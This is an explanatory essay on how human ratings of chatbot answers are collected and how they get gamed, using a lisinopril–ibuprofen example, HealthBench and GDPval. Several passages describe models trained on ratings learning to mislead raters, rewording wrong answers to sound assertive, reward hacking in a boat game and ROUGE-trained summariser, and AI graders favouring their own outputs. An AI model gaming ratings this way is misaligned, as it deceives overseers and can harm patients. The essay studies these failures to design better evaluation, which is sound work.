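# Human ratings of language model outputs, and how to keep them from being gamed

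## What a human rating is and the two uses made of it

A human rating is a person's recorded judgment of something a language model has written. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take a piece of text (the prompt) and produce a reply (the output). A rater judges outputs by stated instructions. Companies and researchers use ratings for two purposes. They measure how good a model is or which of two models is better, and they train models by adjusting them so that their outputs earn higher ratings. These purposes conflict because training a model on a rating can make that rating a less reliable measure of the model's quality. A model's ratings can rise while its answers get no better, which is called gaming whether or not anyone intends it.

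A rater sees a prompt with one or more outputs and answers a set question about them. The question may ask for a score, say from one to five. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, against which the rater marks a single output. Raters' training and the time they spend on each rating vary a great deal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave contractors a description of one or two sentences and had them compare short clips of video games and simulated robots, at three to five seconds a pair. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their raters closely in comparing summaries of Reddit posts. Even after this training, the raters agreed with the researchers only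 77% of the time, but the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

Raters aren't needed when a program can check a model's output against an answer key, as it can with a sum. Most of what people ask of a language model has no such key. Translation is the oldest example. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, point out that a sentence has many correct translations and that usually nobody has a list of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) puts the number of possible outputs for a twenty-word sentence, with a vocabulary of 50,000, at about 10<sup>94</sup>. Some scores can be computed automatically, such as ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, but Stiennon and colleagues regard ROUGE as a rough proxy for the quality they wanted. Christiano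 and colleagues also turned to people because, for some tasks, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, a person can recognise a good attempt without being able to perform one or write down a formula for it.

### Quality, accuracy and trustworthiness

Suppose a man on lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and gets two answers. The first is fluent and friendly. It says yes, the two drugs do not affect each other, then gives a dose, tells him to take it with food, and suggests some stretches. The second is hedged. It says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with lisinopril, can strain the kidneys. An occasional tablet may be fine, it adds, but that depends on his age, his kidneys and his other medicines, so he should ask a pharmacist first. The second answer is correct, while the first is wrong about whether the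 drugs interact. A rater with no medical training has a few minutes to pick the better answer, and "better" could mean at least three things.

It could mean quality, that is, how well the answer serves the request. A rater would be right to credit the fluent answer for being easy to read, covering dose and timing, and adding something useful about the back. According to the 2026 review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, evaluators often found chatbot answers more complete or more helpful than physicians' answers, especially on general questions. Length may explain some of that. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison on real questions about medicines, the median length was 186 words for chatbot answers and 77 for physicians' answers.

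It could also mean accuracy, which clinicians judged separately in several of the studies in the 2026 review. They found occasional errors in answers that were otherwise well received. Accuracy is easier to rate when the rater has a text to check the answer against. Stiennon and colleagues asked whether the statements in a summary appeared in the original post, which any reader willing to take the time can check. The ibuprofen question comes with no such text, so the rater has to know the pharmacology, look it up, or guess.

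To find out whether raters guess well, researchers compare their guesses with a reference label, which is the best available verdict from an answer key, a full test suite or experts without a time limit. Reference labels can also be unreliable. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used physicians to label AI answers to patients' questions. Physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated them much less accurate than the doctors' answers, while another group who did not know saw no significant difference.

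Trustworthiness is the hardest of the three to define. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish it from trust, which is the user's attitude. A system is trustworthy for a given purpose if it can do what the user counts on it to do, and trust is warranted when that trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If their trust doesn't change, it came from something else, such as an attractive interface.

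A single answer is trustworthy if a person would be right to rely on it as heavily as its wording invites. A confident guess that happens to be true is accurate but not trustworthy, because someone who regularly relies on confident guesses will eventually come to harm. A hedged answer tells the reader how much to rely on it and whom to ask next, but hedging alone doesn't make an answer trustworthy. In the data of Shekar and colleagues, one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The physician said no and explained why, while the AI said surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to.

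If the question put to raters is simply "how trustworthy is this answer?", what comes back is how trustworthy it feels. Shekar and colleagues showed lay people a mix of answers by doctors and by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, without naming the source. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, AI answers that physicians had labelled accurate averaged 4.26, and those labelled inaccurate averaged 4.06. The doctors' own answers averaged 3.85, not significantly below the inaccurate ones. So a difference that mattered to physicians moved lay trust by a fifth of a point. (The "inaccurate" group was broad, and took in answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate.)

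A newer survey suggests the opposite. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen short chatbot exchanges about symptoms such as chest pain and rashes. Accuracy was the best predictor of trust. Inaccurate advice scored about two points lower on a seven-point scale, and tone made little difference. Still, 11% to 36% of participants, depending on the exchange, agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate. One likely reason the two studies differ is that GPT-3's errors arose as it answered questions, whereas Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write inaccurate replies on request, which may be easier to spot. They also labelled accuracy themselves, without a clinician. Together, the studies suggest that lay raters trust an answer less when they can see it is false, but that asking how much they trust it will not reveal the errors they miss.

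Felt trust is still worth measuring, because people act on it. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a questionnaire for measuring it, and cites a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism, a form of poisoning, after following advice on cutting down salt. But a high score on such a questionnaire measures only the user's trust, not whether the advice was safe.

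### Benchmark use and training target

When people use ratings as a benchmark, they only measure or compare models. If raters prefer the fluent answer about ibuprofen, the score is misleading, but the model doesn't change. Ratings can also be a training target, which is a quantity that training changes the model to raise. If raters prefer the fluent answer in that case, training makes the model write more answers like it.

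The best-known way of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters first compare pairs of outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a rater would prefer. Finally, the language model writes many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model towards whatever scores well. Developers use a reward model because people are slow and expensive. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of what their programs did. The reward model also applies the raters' habits to outputs they never see. If they favoured smooth and confident medical answers, for example, the language model can learn to write that way on new questions.

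Human ratings were used to measure language systems long before they were used to train them. Freitag and colleagues recount that the ALPAC report of 1966, an early review of machine translation, had a method for judging translations by intelligibility and fidelity, which are similar to quality and accuracy. In the 1990s evaluators for DARPA, the American defence research agency, scored fluency and adequacy from 1 to 5. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) criticises the vague wording of that scale. Machine translation's main yearly contest moved from five-point scores to rankings and later to a 100-point scale. Search engines use human judges too. Google has more than 10,000 people comparing search results, and their ratings help to measure the system but do not directly move any page's rank. Search was also one of the first areas to train systems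 on human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to methods that learned to rank results from people's explicit verdicts or their clicks. Translation researchers followed in 2017 with simulated star ratings, and then used real ones. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) improved a translation system using ratings of just 800 translations. Christiano and colleagues had meanwhile developed the modern form of RLHF on games and simulated robots, and Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries written by large language models.

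A reward model and an evaluation metric do much the same job, since each takes in a piece of text and returns a number for how good it is. Gehrmann (2025) makes this point in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. He wants the two research communities to share methods but argues that, because of Goodhart's law, neither tool should replace the other.

### Why a rating can stop measuring

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about schools. Test scores can be a fair guide to what pupils know, but they become a poor one once teachers teach the test instead of the subject.

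Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gets 70 right. Raters accept 65 of the right answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so they approve 75 answers in total. That is a decent estimate of the true 70. The raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept as right, is 10 in 30, or a third.

Suppose the model is then trained to raise approval. It could correct its wrong answers, which takes medical knowledge it may not have, or it could reword the 20 wrong answers that raters caught until they read as smoothly as the 10 that raters missed. If training leads only to rewording, approval rises to 95, correctness stays at 70, and the false positive rate goes from a third to 100%. The same raters are as careful as before, but the outputs they see now come from a process that selects for whatever they fail to catch.

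*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem using three quantities: correctness, as careful experts without a time limit would establish it; approval by individual raters who are short of time; and the training reward, usually a reward model's prediction of that approval. Each of the last two is an easier-to-obtain substitute for the quantity before it and inherits that quantity's faults. If raters are susceptible to rhetoric, a reward model trained on their verdicts will probably reward rhetoric, and a language model that learns to use it may then sway the raters too. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. Similar faults in reward models are well documented, however, and Gehrmann's survey lists work showing that these models can favour confident wording, extra length, and style over content.

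Goodhart's law is an adage, however, and the amount of damage varies. When raters catch nearly every error, a model can most easily get high ratings by being right, so training on ratings improves the answers as well as the score. By training on ratings, Stiennon and colleagues produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones, although this result also relied on raters' judgments.

### Who can game a rating

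Gaming a rating sometimes involves cheating. On a public site where anyone may vote for the better of two answers, a company's friends or rivals can cast false votes. Paid raters can click through without reading, and Freitag and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers' ratings of translations need filtering for this reason. Developers can also game a rating without tampering with votes, by choosing what to submit. A company that tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score will make the model look better than it is, because part of that score is luck. It can also tune a model to the habits of one leaderboard's voters, a risk Gehrmann raises by quoting Singh and colleagues.

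A model can learn to game ratings through training without anyone intending it. Training makes whatever scored well more likely and whatever scored badly less likely, regardless of why it scored that way. Wen and colleagues list earlier cases in which nobody had set out to deceive. A program trained to play a boat game learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly because that earned points. A summarising model trained to raise its ROUGE score produced barely readable summaries. The developers wanted a good player and a good summariser, and the results can be explained without assuming that the programs intended anything. A medical chatbot could drift towards the fluent, wrong answer about ibuprofen in the same way, even with honest raters and a well-meaning developer, because raters kept scoring fluent answers higher on questions where they could not tell right from wrong.

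## Deciding what to ask the raters

Raters who would otherwise miss the error in the fluent ibuprofen answer may find it if they are asked about the sentence that contains it. Researchers mostly use four formats: overall scores, pairwise comparisons, rubrics, and claim-by-claim checking, where raters compare each statement in an answer with a source.

### One answer in four formats

An overall score is the cheapest rating to collect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked raters to imagine they had sent the prompt themselves and to rate how happy they would be with each reply, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Such scores are easy to average and track over time, and they let raters react to things nobody thought to list. But the man with the sore back would probably be happier with a clear yes, a dose and some stretches than with a warning and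 a suggestion to go to the pharmacy. If the fluent answer got a 5 and the hedged one a 3, a developer could not tell from the scores that one of the answers was wrong.

With pairwise comparison, raters don't have to decide what a score of 3 means, and they can judge answers that differ only slightly. But the result is only relative, so the better of two wrong answers can still win. In the ibuprofen pair, the answers disagree about whether the drugs interact, so a curious rater might look it up, while others will pick whichever answer reads better. Scoring and comparing can also be combined. Hosking and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters agreed most when they saw several outputs for one prompt but scored each separately, and their own study showed raters two outputs at a time.

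Whoever writes a rubric decides in advance what a good answer must contain. Here is a made-up rubric for the ibuprofen question, with the points each answer would earn.

| Criterion | Points | Fluent answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says ibuprofen can strain the kidneys or raise blood pressure in someone on lisinopril | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor first | +5 | 0 | 5 |
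| Suggests something else for the back pain | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| States that the two drugs do not affect each other | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total, out of a possible 18 | | −3 | 15 |

The rubric now makes the error obvious, but only because its author already knew about it. An author who hadn't thought of the interaction might have written criteria about dose, timing and clarity, and the fluent answer would have scored higher.

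In claim-by-claim checking, the rater marks each statement as supported, unsupported or contradicted by a source, such as the leaflets that come with the two medicines. The fluent answer makes five statements. The leaflets support the dose and the advice to take it with food. They contradict the statement that the drugs do not affect each other, because ibuprofen belongs to a group of painkillers that lisinopril's leaflet warns about. The rater can find this error without knowing any pharmacology. The flat "yes" is unsupported, since the leaflet tells patients to ask first. The advice about stretches is probably harmless, but it is also unsupported because the leaflets don't mention it. A count of supported statements would treat a risky claim and a harmless one alike, so somebody still has to decide which failures matter.

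Claim-by-claim checking has a weakness too, since it can miss what an answer leaves out. A third answer might give a correct dose, say to take it with food, and never mention lisinopril. Every statement in it is true, so raters would have nothing to mark as contradicted, but it would lose eight points under the rubric's first criterion.

Raters who give an overall score or a comparison will catch the error in the original pair only if they suspect it. Raters who use a rubric will catch it if the rubric's author foresaw it, and raters who check each claim will catch it if the source covers it.

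### Assertive answers hide their errors

Hosking and colleagues provide early evidence on what overall scores miss. They had one group of crowd workers mark whether each output contained each of ten kinds of error, while a separate group gave overall scores. They then estimated, across 900 outputs, how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors, and errors in which the output misrepresented the user's request, lowered it much less.

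Their second experiment tested whether tone affects the error checks too. They instructed the models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for short, simple words or for complex, technical language. Crowd workers judged 1,500 of the outputs without seeing the instructions, and the researchers checked 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

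| Style the model was told to use | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers reported the most errors in the cautious outputs and the fewest in the assertive ones, which is the reverse of the actual order. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd workers' error reports did not vary significantly with complexity, although the researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex outputs than in the simple ones.

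The researchers were checking outputs for their own experiment and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Each of the five styles had only about sixty of the 300 outputs, so the difference between 20% and 25% is about three outputs. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by a few outputs. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the result concerns how people read, and there is less reason to think that has changed. However, the survey by Denecke and Gabarron found that tone made little difference to trust, though its inaccurate replies may have been unusually easy to spot.

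Asking raters directly about factual errors was evidently not enough, even though the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters earned 60 pence per pair of outputs, at a median of just over £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. In that time a rater can look up whatever seems doubtful, but an assertive answer raises fewer doubts. Checking claim by claim should help, if raters have time for it, because it makes them look at the confident sentences too.

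The order of the questions also matters. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an output that a model had written for a completely different prompt. Raters marked these outputs as factually wrong more often, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an output's facts less true. Apparently their bad impression of the output affected their other judgments. Raters who had just searched for errors also gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. Developers who want separate measurements should give each question to different raters, as Hosking and colleagues did. If they want an overall score that takes account of errors, they should ask about the errors first.

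### What the rater has heard about the model

Raters may also arrive with opinions about the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people in the United States each work with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Every participant first read a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page accurately described the assigned model for a third of participants, a better model for another third (someone using GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5), and a worse one for the rest. Participants then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

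The description people read affected their ratings before they had used the model. On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, people who had read an inflated description gave the model an average of 4.21, compared with 4.05 for an accurate description and 3.96 for one that understated its abilities. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, the averages were 5.46, 5.33 and 4.79. After the three tasks, people who had expected too much lowered their ratings and those who had expected too little raised them, so the gap narrowed but did not close. The quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 scored against a rubric, depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

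Morabito and colleagues then examined what explained the change in each person's ratings. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on whether the model had met expectations showed a change about half a standard deviation more favourable, on both scales. Gains in participants' confidence in their own ability at the tasks predicted the change almost as well. The quality of the finished work did not significantly predict it (standardised effects of −0.01 and 0.11).

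The evidence is too weak to support the paper's subtitle claim that user evaluations reflect expectations more than performance. The quality scores GPT-5 assigned correlated at only about 0.3 with human judges' scores. The human judges agreed with each other no better, but measurement that noisy would hide part of any real link between quality and user ratings. Asking users whether a model met their expectations is also close to asking whether their opinion of it has gone up. And participants rated a model after a whole session, which is a different task from comparing two answers side by side.

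The result for first impressions is convincing, however, and the remedy takes little effort. Raters should not know which model wrote an answer. Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding the model's name or measuring raters' expectations alongside their ratings. They point out that hiding the name only works if raters can't recognise the model from its writing.

### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), it now appears in AI companies' technical reports as the core of their health testing. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the benchmark's 5,000 conversations came from synthetic generation and from people deliberately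 testing models' weaknesses, so they are not records of real consultations. For each conversation, the physicians' rubric lists what a good reply should do and what it should avoid. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Scoring works as in the ibuprofen table. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total it could have earned. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, not the physicians, checks each reply against each criterion.

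To check this grader, OpenAI collected physicians' yes-or-no decisions on the same kind of question. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the data contain 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians, usually with two physicians on each case. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time in both comparisons. OpenAI also reports a macro F1 score of 0.709, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed. The equal weighting matters because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would look accurate on a simple count.

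This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4.1 can apply a criterion roughly as a physician would, but the physicians' decisions covered only 34 general criteria out of 48,562. Another concern is that GPT-4.1 was also one of the models being graded. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it was one of the two models that outscored physicians.

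Borgohain and Mariathas also looked at why physicians disagreed, which they did on 22.5% of the cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Neither explains much of the disagreement, but the people writing the task can fix missing context. A rater would judge the ibuprofen answers better knowing the man's age and whether his kidneys are healthy.

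### Errors that the rubric does not mention

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous error if no criterion covers it. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They took OpenAI o3's answers to a sample of 500 HealthBench questions, had another model insert a single medical error into a copy of each answer, and scored both versions against the original rubric. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

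Most often, the rubric gave the original answer and the one with a planted error the same score. Farrow and colleagues measured how reliably the rubric preferred the original, on a scale where 1 means always and 0.5 is chance, and HealthBench scored 0.599. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor built on clinicians' questions, did hardly better than chance. It averages about two criteria per question, compared with HealthBench's eleven, so there are fewer criteria that could catch an error. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although clinicians agreed about how serious they were. The 0.599 figure is rough, because planted errors may differ from the ones models make by themselves and nobody had verified that the original answers were free of mistakes, but these limitations don't easily explain the ties.

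The criteria that catch errors name a specific medical fact. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used rubrics written by a model that had been given the relevant medical knowledge. When they removed the fact-checking criteria, ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%. The rubric is supposed to keep the grader from having to rely on what it already knows, and a criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate" doesn't do that.

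Another weakness of adding up points is that points earned in one place can make up for points lost in another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory for this reason. In the ibuprofen rubric, a penalty of 2 instead of 8 would have let good advice about the back cancel a false statement about the kidneys. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but an answer could meet 10 and still contain a dangerous sentence. It would be safer to fail any answer that contains certain errors. The number of points assigned to each item is also a matter of judgment, and *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for weighting one item above another.

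The phrasing of a criterion can shift the score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) studied the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, some of which give full points for doing "at least one of the following". Splitting these into separate items, with the points shared equally, lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8 to 16 points. Splitting criteria that demanded "all of the following" raised scores by about 19 points, because partial answers now received some credit. The ranking of the six models didn't change, which is reassuring for anyone choosing between them. It is less reassuring for claims about a model's absolute level or how it compares with people, since the comparison included no physicians' answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 outperforms doctors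 on this benchmark. HealthBench Professional does adjust its scores for the length of the answer.

Claim-by-claim checking can catch some of the errors that rubrics miss. Farrow and colleagues ran an automated checker on 380 pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. The checker splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each, and flags those it can't support. It picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged it in 87.5% of those, catching about 78% overall. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since o3 makes mistakes too, but nobody checked. Farrow and colleagues left omissions out of the test, for the reason the third ibuprofen answer illustrates.

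So a medical evaluation probably needs both a rubric to check what the answer must include and claim-by-claim checking to catch what it should not have said. Using both costs more than collecting an overall score, which is still the better choice for measuring whether people like an answer. Omissions from the rubric do more harm when developers also train models on rubric scores, because the training doesn't discourage errors that no criterion penalises.

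### Asking about trustworthiness

Raters asked directly how much they trust an answer are likely to be influenced by how persuasive it is. Hosking and colleagues asked a third group of raters how assertive and persuasive each output was, and their ratings had a 0.68 correlation with the overall quality scores from other people. Good answers may sound more assured, so this doesn't prove that assurance raised the scores. But it suggests that raters asked for a general impression will have trouble separating quality from assurance.

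It is safer to ask raters about things they can check without relying on their feelings. Three of the error types that Farrow and colleagues planted are useful here: overconfidence, invented evidence, and the omission of a critical step. Their clinical reviewers often disagreed about whether overconfidence and invented evidence were significant, because these errors change how sure the reader feels without necessarily changing the treatment. A question about harm alone would miss them, so each needs its own question.

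For overconfidence, the rater compares how sure the answer sounds with how strong the evidence is, and can mark it down for being too timid as well as too bold. Otherwise a model could score well by always recommending a doctor. For evidence, the rater has to open the source and find the passage, because a real source may not support the claim, and judging by plausibility lets through some invented references and rejects some genuine ones. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion about fabricated evidence to a rubric, the automated grader caught 90.6% of the planted cases but also frequently flagged genuine studies, especially recent ones. For omissions, the rater should decide, before reading the answer, what the person needs to know, because gaps can be hard to notice in a fluent answer.

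An instruction for the ibuprofen question might read as follows. The wording is an untested illustration.

> You will see a patient's question, two medicine leaflets and one answer. Please don't rate how convincing, friendly or well written the answer is.
>
> 1. Before opening the answer, read the question and the leaflets. Write down anything this person must know to act safely.
> 2. Open the answer. Copy each statement the person might act on and mark it as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the leaflets. Paste in the sentence you relied on.
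> 3. For each statement, say whether the answer sounds too certain, not certain enough or about right, given the evidence.
> 4. If the answer cites a source, open it. Check whether it exists and supports the statement.
> 5. List anything you wrote down in step 1 that is missing from the answer.
> 6. Could someone who followed this answer exactly come to harm? If so, say how. "I can't tell" is an acceptable reply.

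A rater following these steps would list the interaction before reading the fluent answer. The rater would then find the contradicted statement in step 2, record in step 3 that the answer made it with complete certainty, and see in step 5 that the warning about the kidneys was missing. The hedged answer should do well, although a strict rater might mark "an occasional tablet may be fine" as unsupported. The third answer gives the correct dose but doesn't mention lisinopril, so it would pass steps 2 to 4 and fail step 5.

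## Choosing raters and giving them the means to check

Anyone who collects ratings has to decide whom to ask and how much time, material and help to give them. A rater with three minutes can't work through six steps and two medicine leaflets, however clear the instructions are. The man with the sore back is even less able to judge the reply, since he asked about ibuprofen because he didn't know the answer. A pharmacist would probably see the error in the fluent reply immediately, but pharmacists are expensive and most prompts aren't about medicines.

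### Users, crowd workers, contractors and experts

Users rate answers by pressing thumbs-up or voting on a public site. Crowd workers pick up short tasks on websites such as Prolific. Contractors do the same kind of rating for weeks or months and learn a company's guidelines. Domain experts work in the field the answers are about.

| Rater | Cost | What they can verify | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
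| User | Almost nothing | Whether the answer met their need, or the code ran | Rewarding a pleasant answer whose mistakes come to light later or never |
| Crowd worker | Low; about £13 an hour in the study by Hosking and colleagues | Facts that a quick search settles | Skimming, and checking only what sounds doubtful |
| Trained contractor | Hourly pay plus training | Whether an answer follows detailed guidelines | Guessing on subjects outside their knowledge |
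| Domain expert | Often tens of dollars per judgment | Technical claims, and what an answer leaves out | Differing over emphasis and style; missing errors outside a narrow specialty |

Changing the raters can change which system ranks first. Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators, who could see the whole document, to evaluate output from the top systems in the 2020 machine translation contest. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the contest's crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones.

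Crowd workers do reasonably well on small questions they can look up. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people from Prolific whether single sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. The raters could search the web and checked about 25 sentences an hour. Their verdicts matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time.

At that pace, a report of 200 sentences would take a full working day to check. A rater with ten minutes has to sample or skim it, and will tend to judge it by layout, tone and length. Outputs are also getting longer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the human at the end of the chain as fast becoming its weak link. When chatbots wrote single paragraphs, a careful layperson with a search engine could often stand in for an expert. A layperson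 is a weaker substitute when the output is a set of accounts or a legal memo, where finding the error may mean redoing part of the work.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the effort needed to get expert judgment on professional work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accountancy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs and supplied a finished piece of work for each. OpenAI had put them through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

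Other experts from the same occupation then rated the work on 220 of the tasks. Each expert read the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained the ranking in writing. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes to do the task itself. At median wages, the review cost about $86. Every model completed each task three times and three experts graded each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At $86 each, those would cost about $170,000, although experts presumably worked faster on tasks they had already seen.

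Even with that much time, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that counts a tie against a win as half an agreement. Random ratings would agree 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably reflects taste, since the experts were free to weigh style and format along with correctness. They judged Claude Opus 4.1, from Anthropic, to be especially good on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its documents for formatting faults, its win rate rose by five points. Text running off a slide does make the deck worse, so the experts were right to mark it down, but a single win rate doesn't show how much of an improvement came from formatting and how much from, say, better arithmetic.

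Blinding was also incomplete. The researchers removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. An expert who favoured one model could sometimes have guessed which outputs came from it.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked more experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. About 23% of the new ratings favoured the model, and about 3% called its work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The win rate counts a catastrophic loss the same as a narrow one, so a developer who cares about harm also needs to ask raters how bad the losses are.

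To save money, the researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with each other. This small gap makes the grader look closer to an expert than it is, because averaging several experts cancels much of their random disagreement, while a grader with a consistent preference repeats it on every task. This grader agreed with experts less when judging OpenAI's own stronger models, and the researchers cite evidence that models often favour their own answers. They still recommend using human experts.

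Others have gone ahead with automated judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to grade GDPval tasks, and the model's grades matched those of human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%.

Models have since overtaken the professionals on this measure. In the original study, the top model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported 70.9% for that model, as judged by human experts. The following April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI then left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called the omission odd for a company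 claiming human-level performance at work.

A fixed human baseline becomes less useful for telling models apart as their scores against it approach 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest comparing new models with stronger models instead. This would make it somewhat easier to distinguish the best models, but experts would have to choose between two pieces of work that may both be better than their own.

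### Deadlines, sources and pay

Most raters get much less time than GDPval's experts. In September 2025 the Guardian published *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, about people who rated Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater's time limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words. The article also describes a worker without medical expertise who had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

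TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic had stopped letting raters skip prompts that required specialist knowledge they lacked. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google responded that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, which is true. A note is much better than a silent guess, but it only helps if whoever computes the score reads it. These accounts come from a few workers on one company's projects, so they can't establish how common such conditions are.

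A developer can set a more sensible time limit by timing a few careful people on a trial batch and allowing most raters at least that long. Time limits are useful for learning what a hurried user would believe, and Wen and colleagues used them in their study of misled raters, but they are a poor way to find out whether an answer is correct. Raters should also still be able to answer "I can't tell", so that the item can go to someone able to judge it.

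Raters also need a way to check the answers, such as being able to run the program for a coding question or see the formulas behind the totals in a spreadsheet. Automated graders need this too. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of their 220 tasks from automated grading, some because the grader had no internet access and others because it could run only one programming language.

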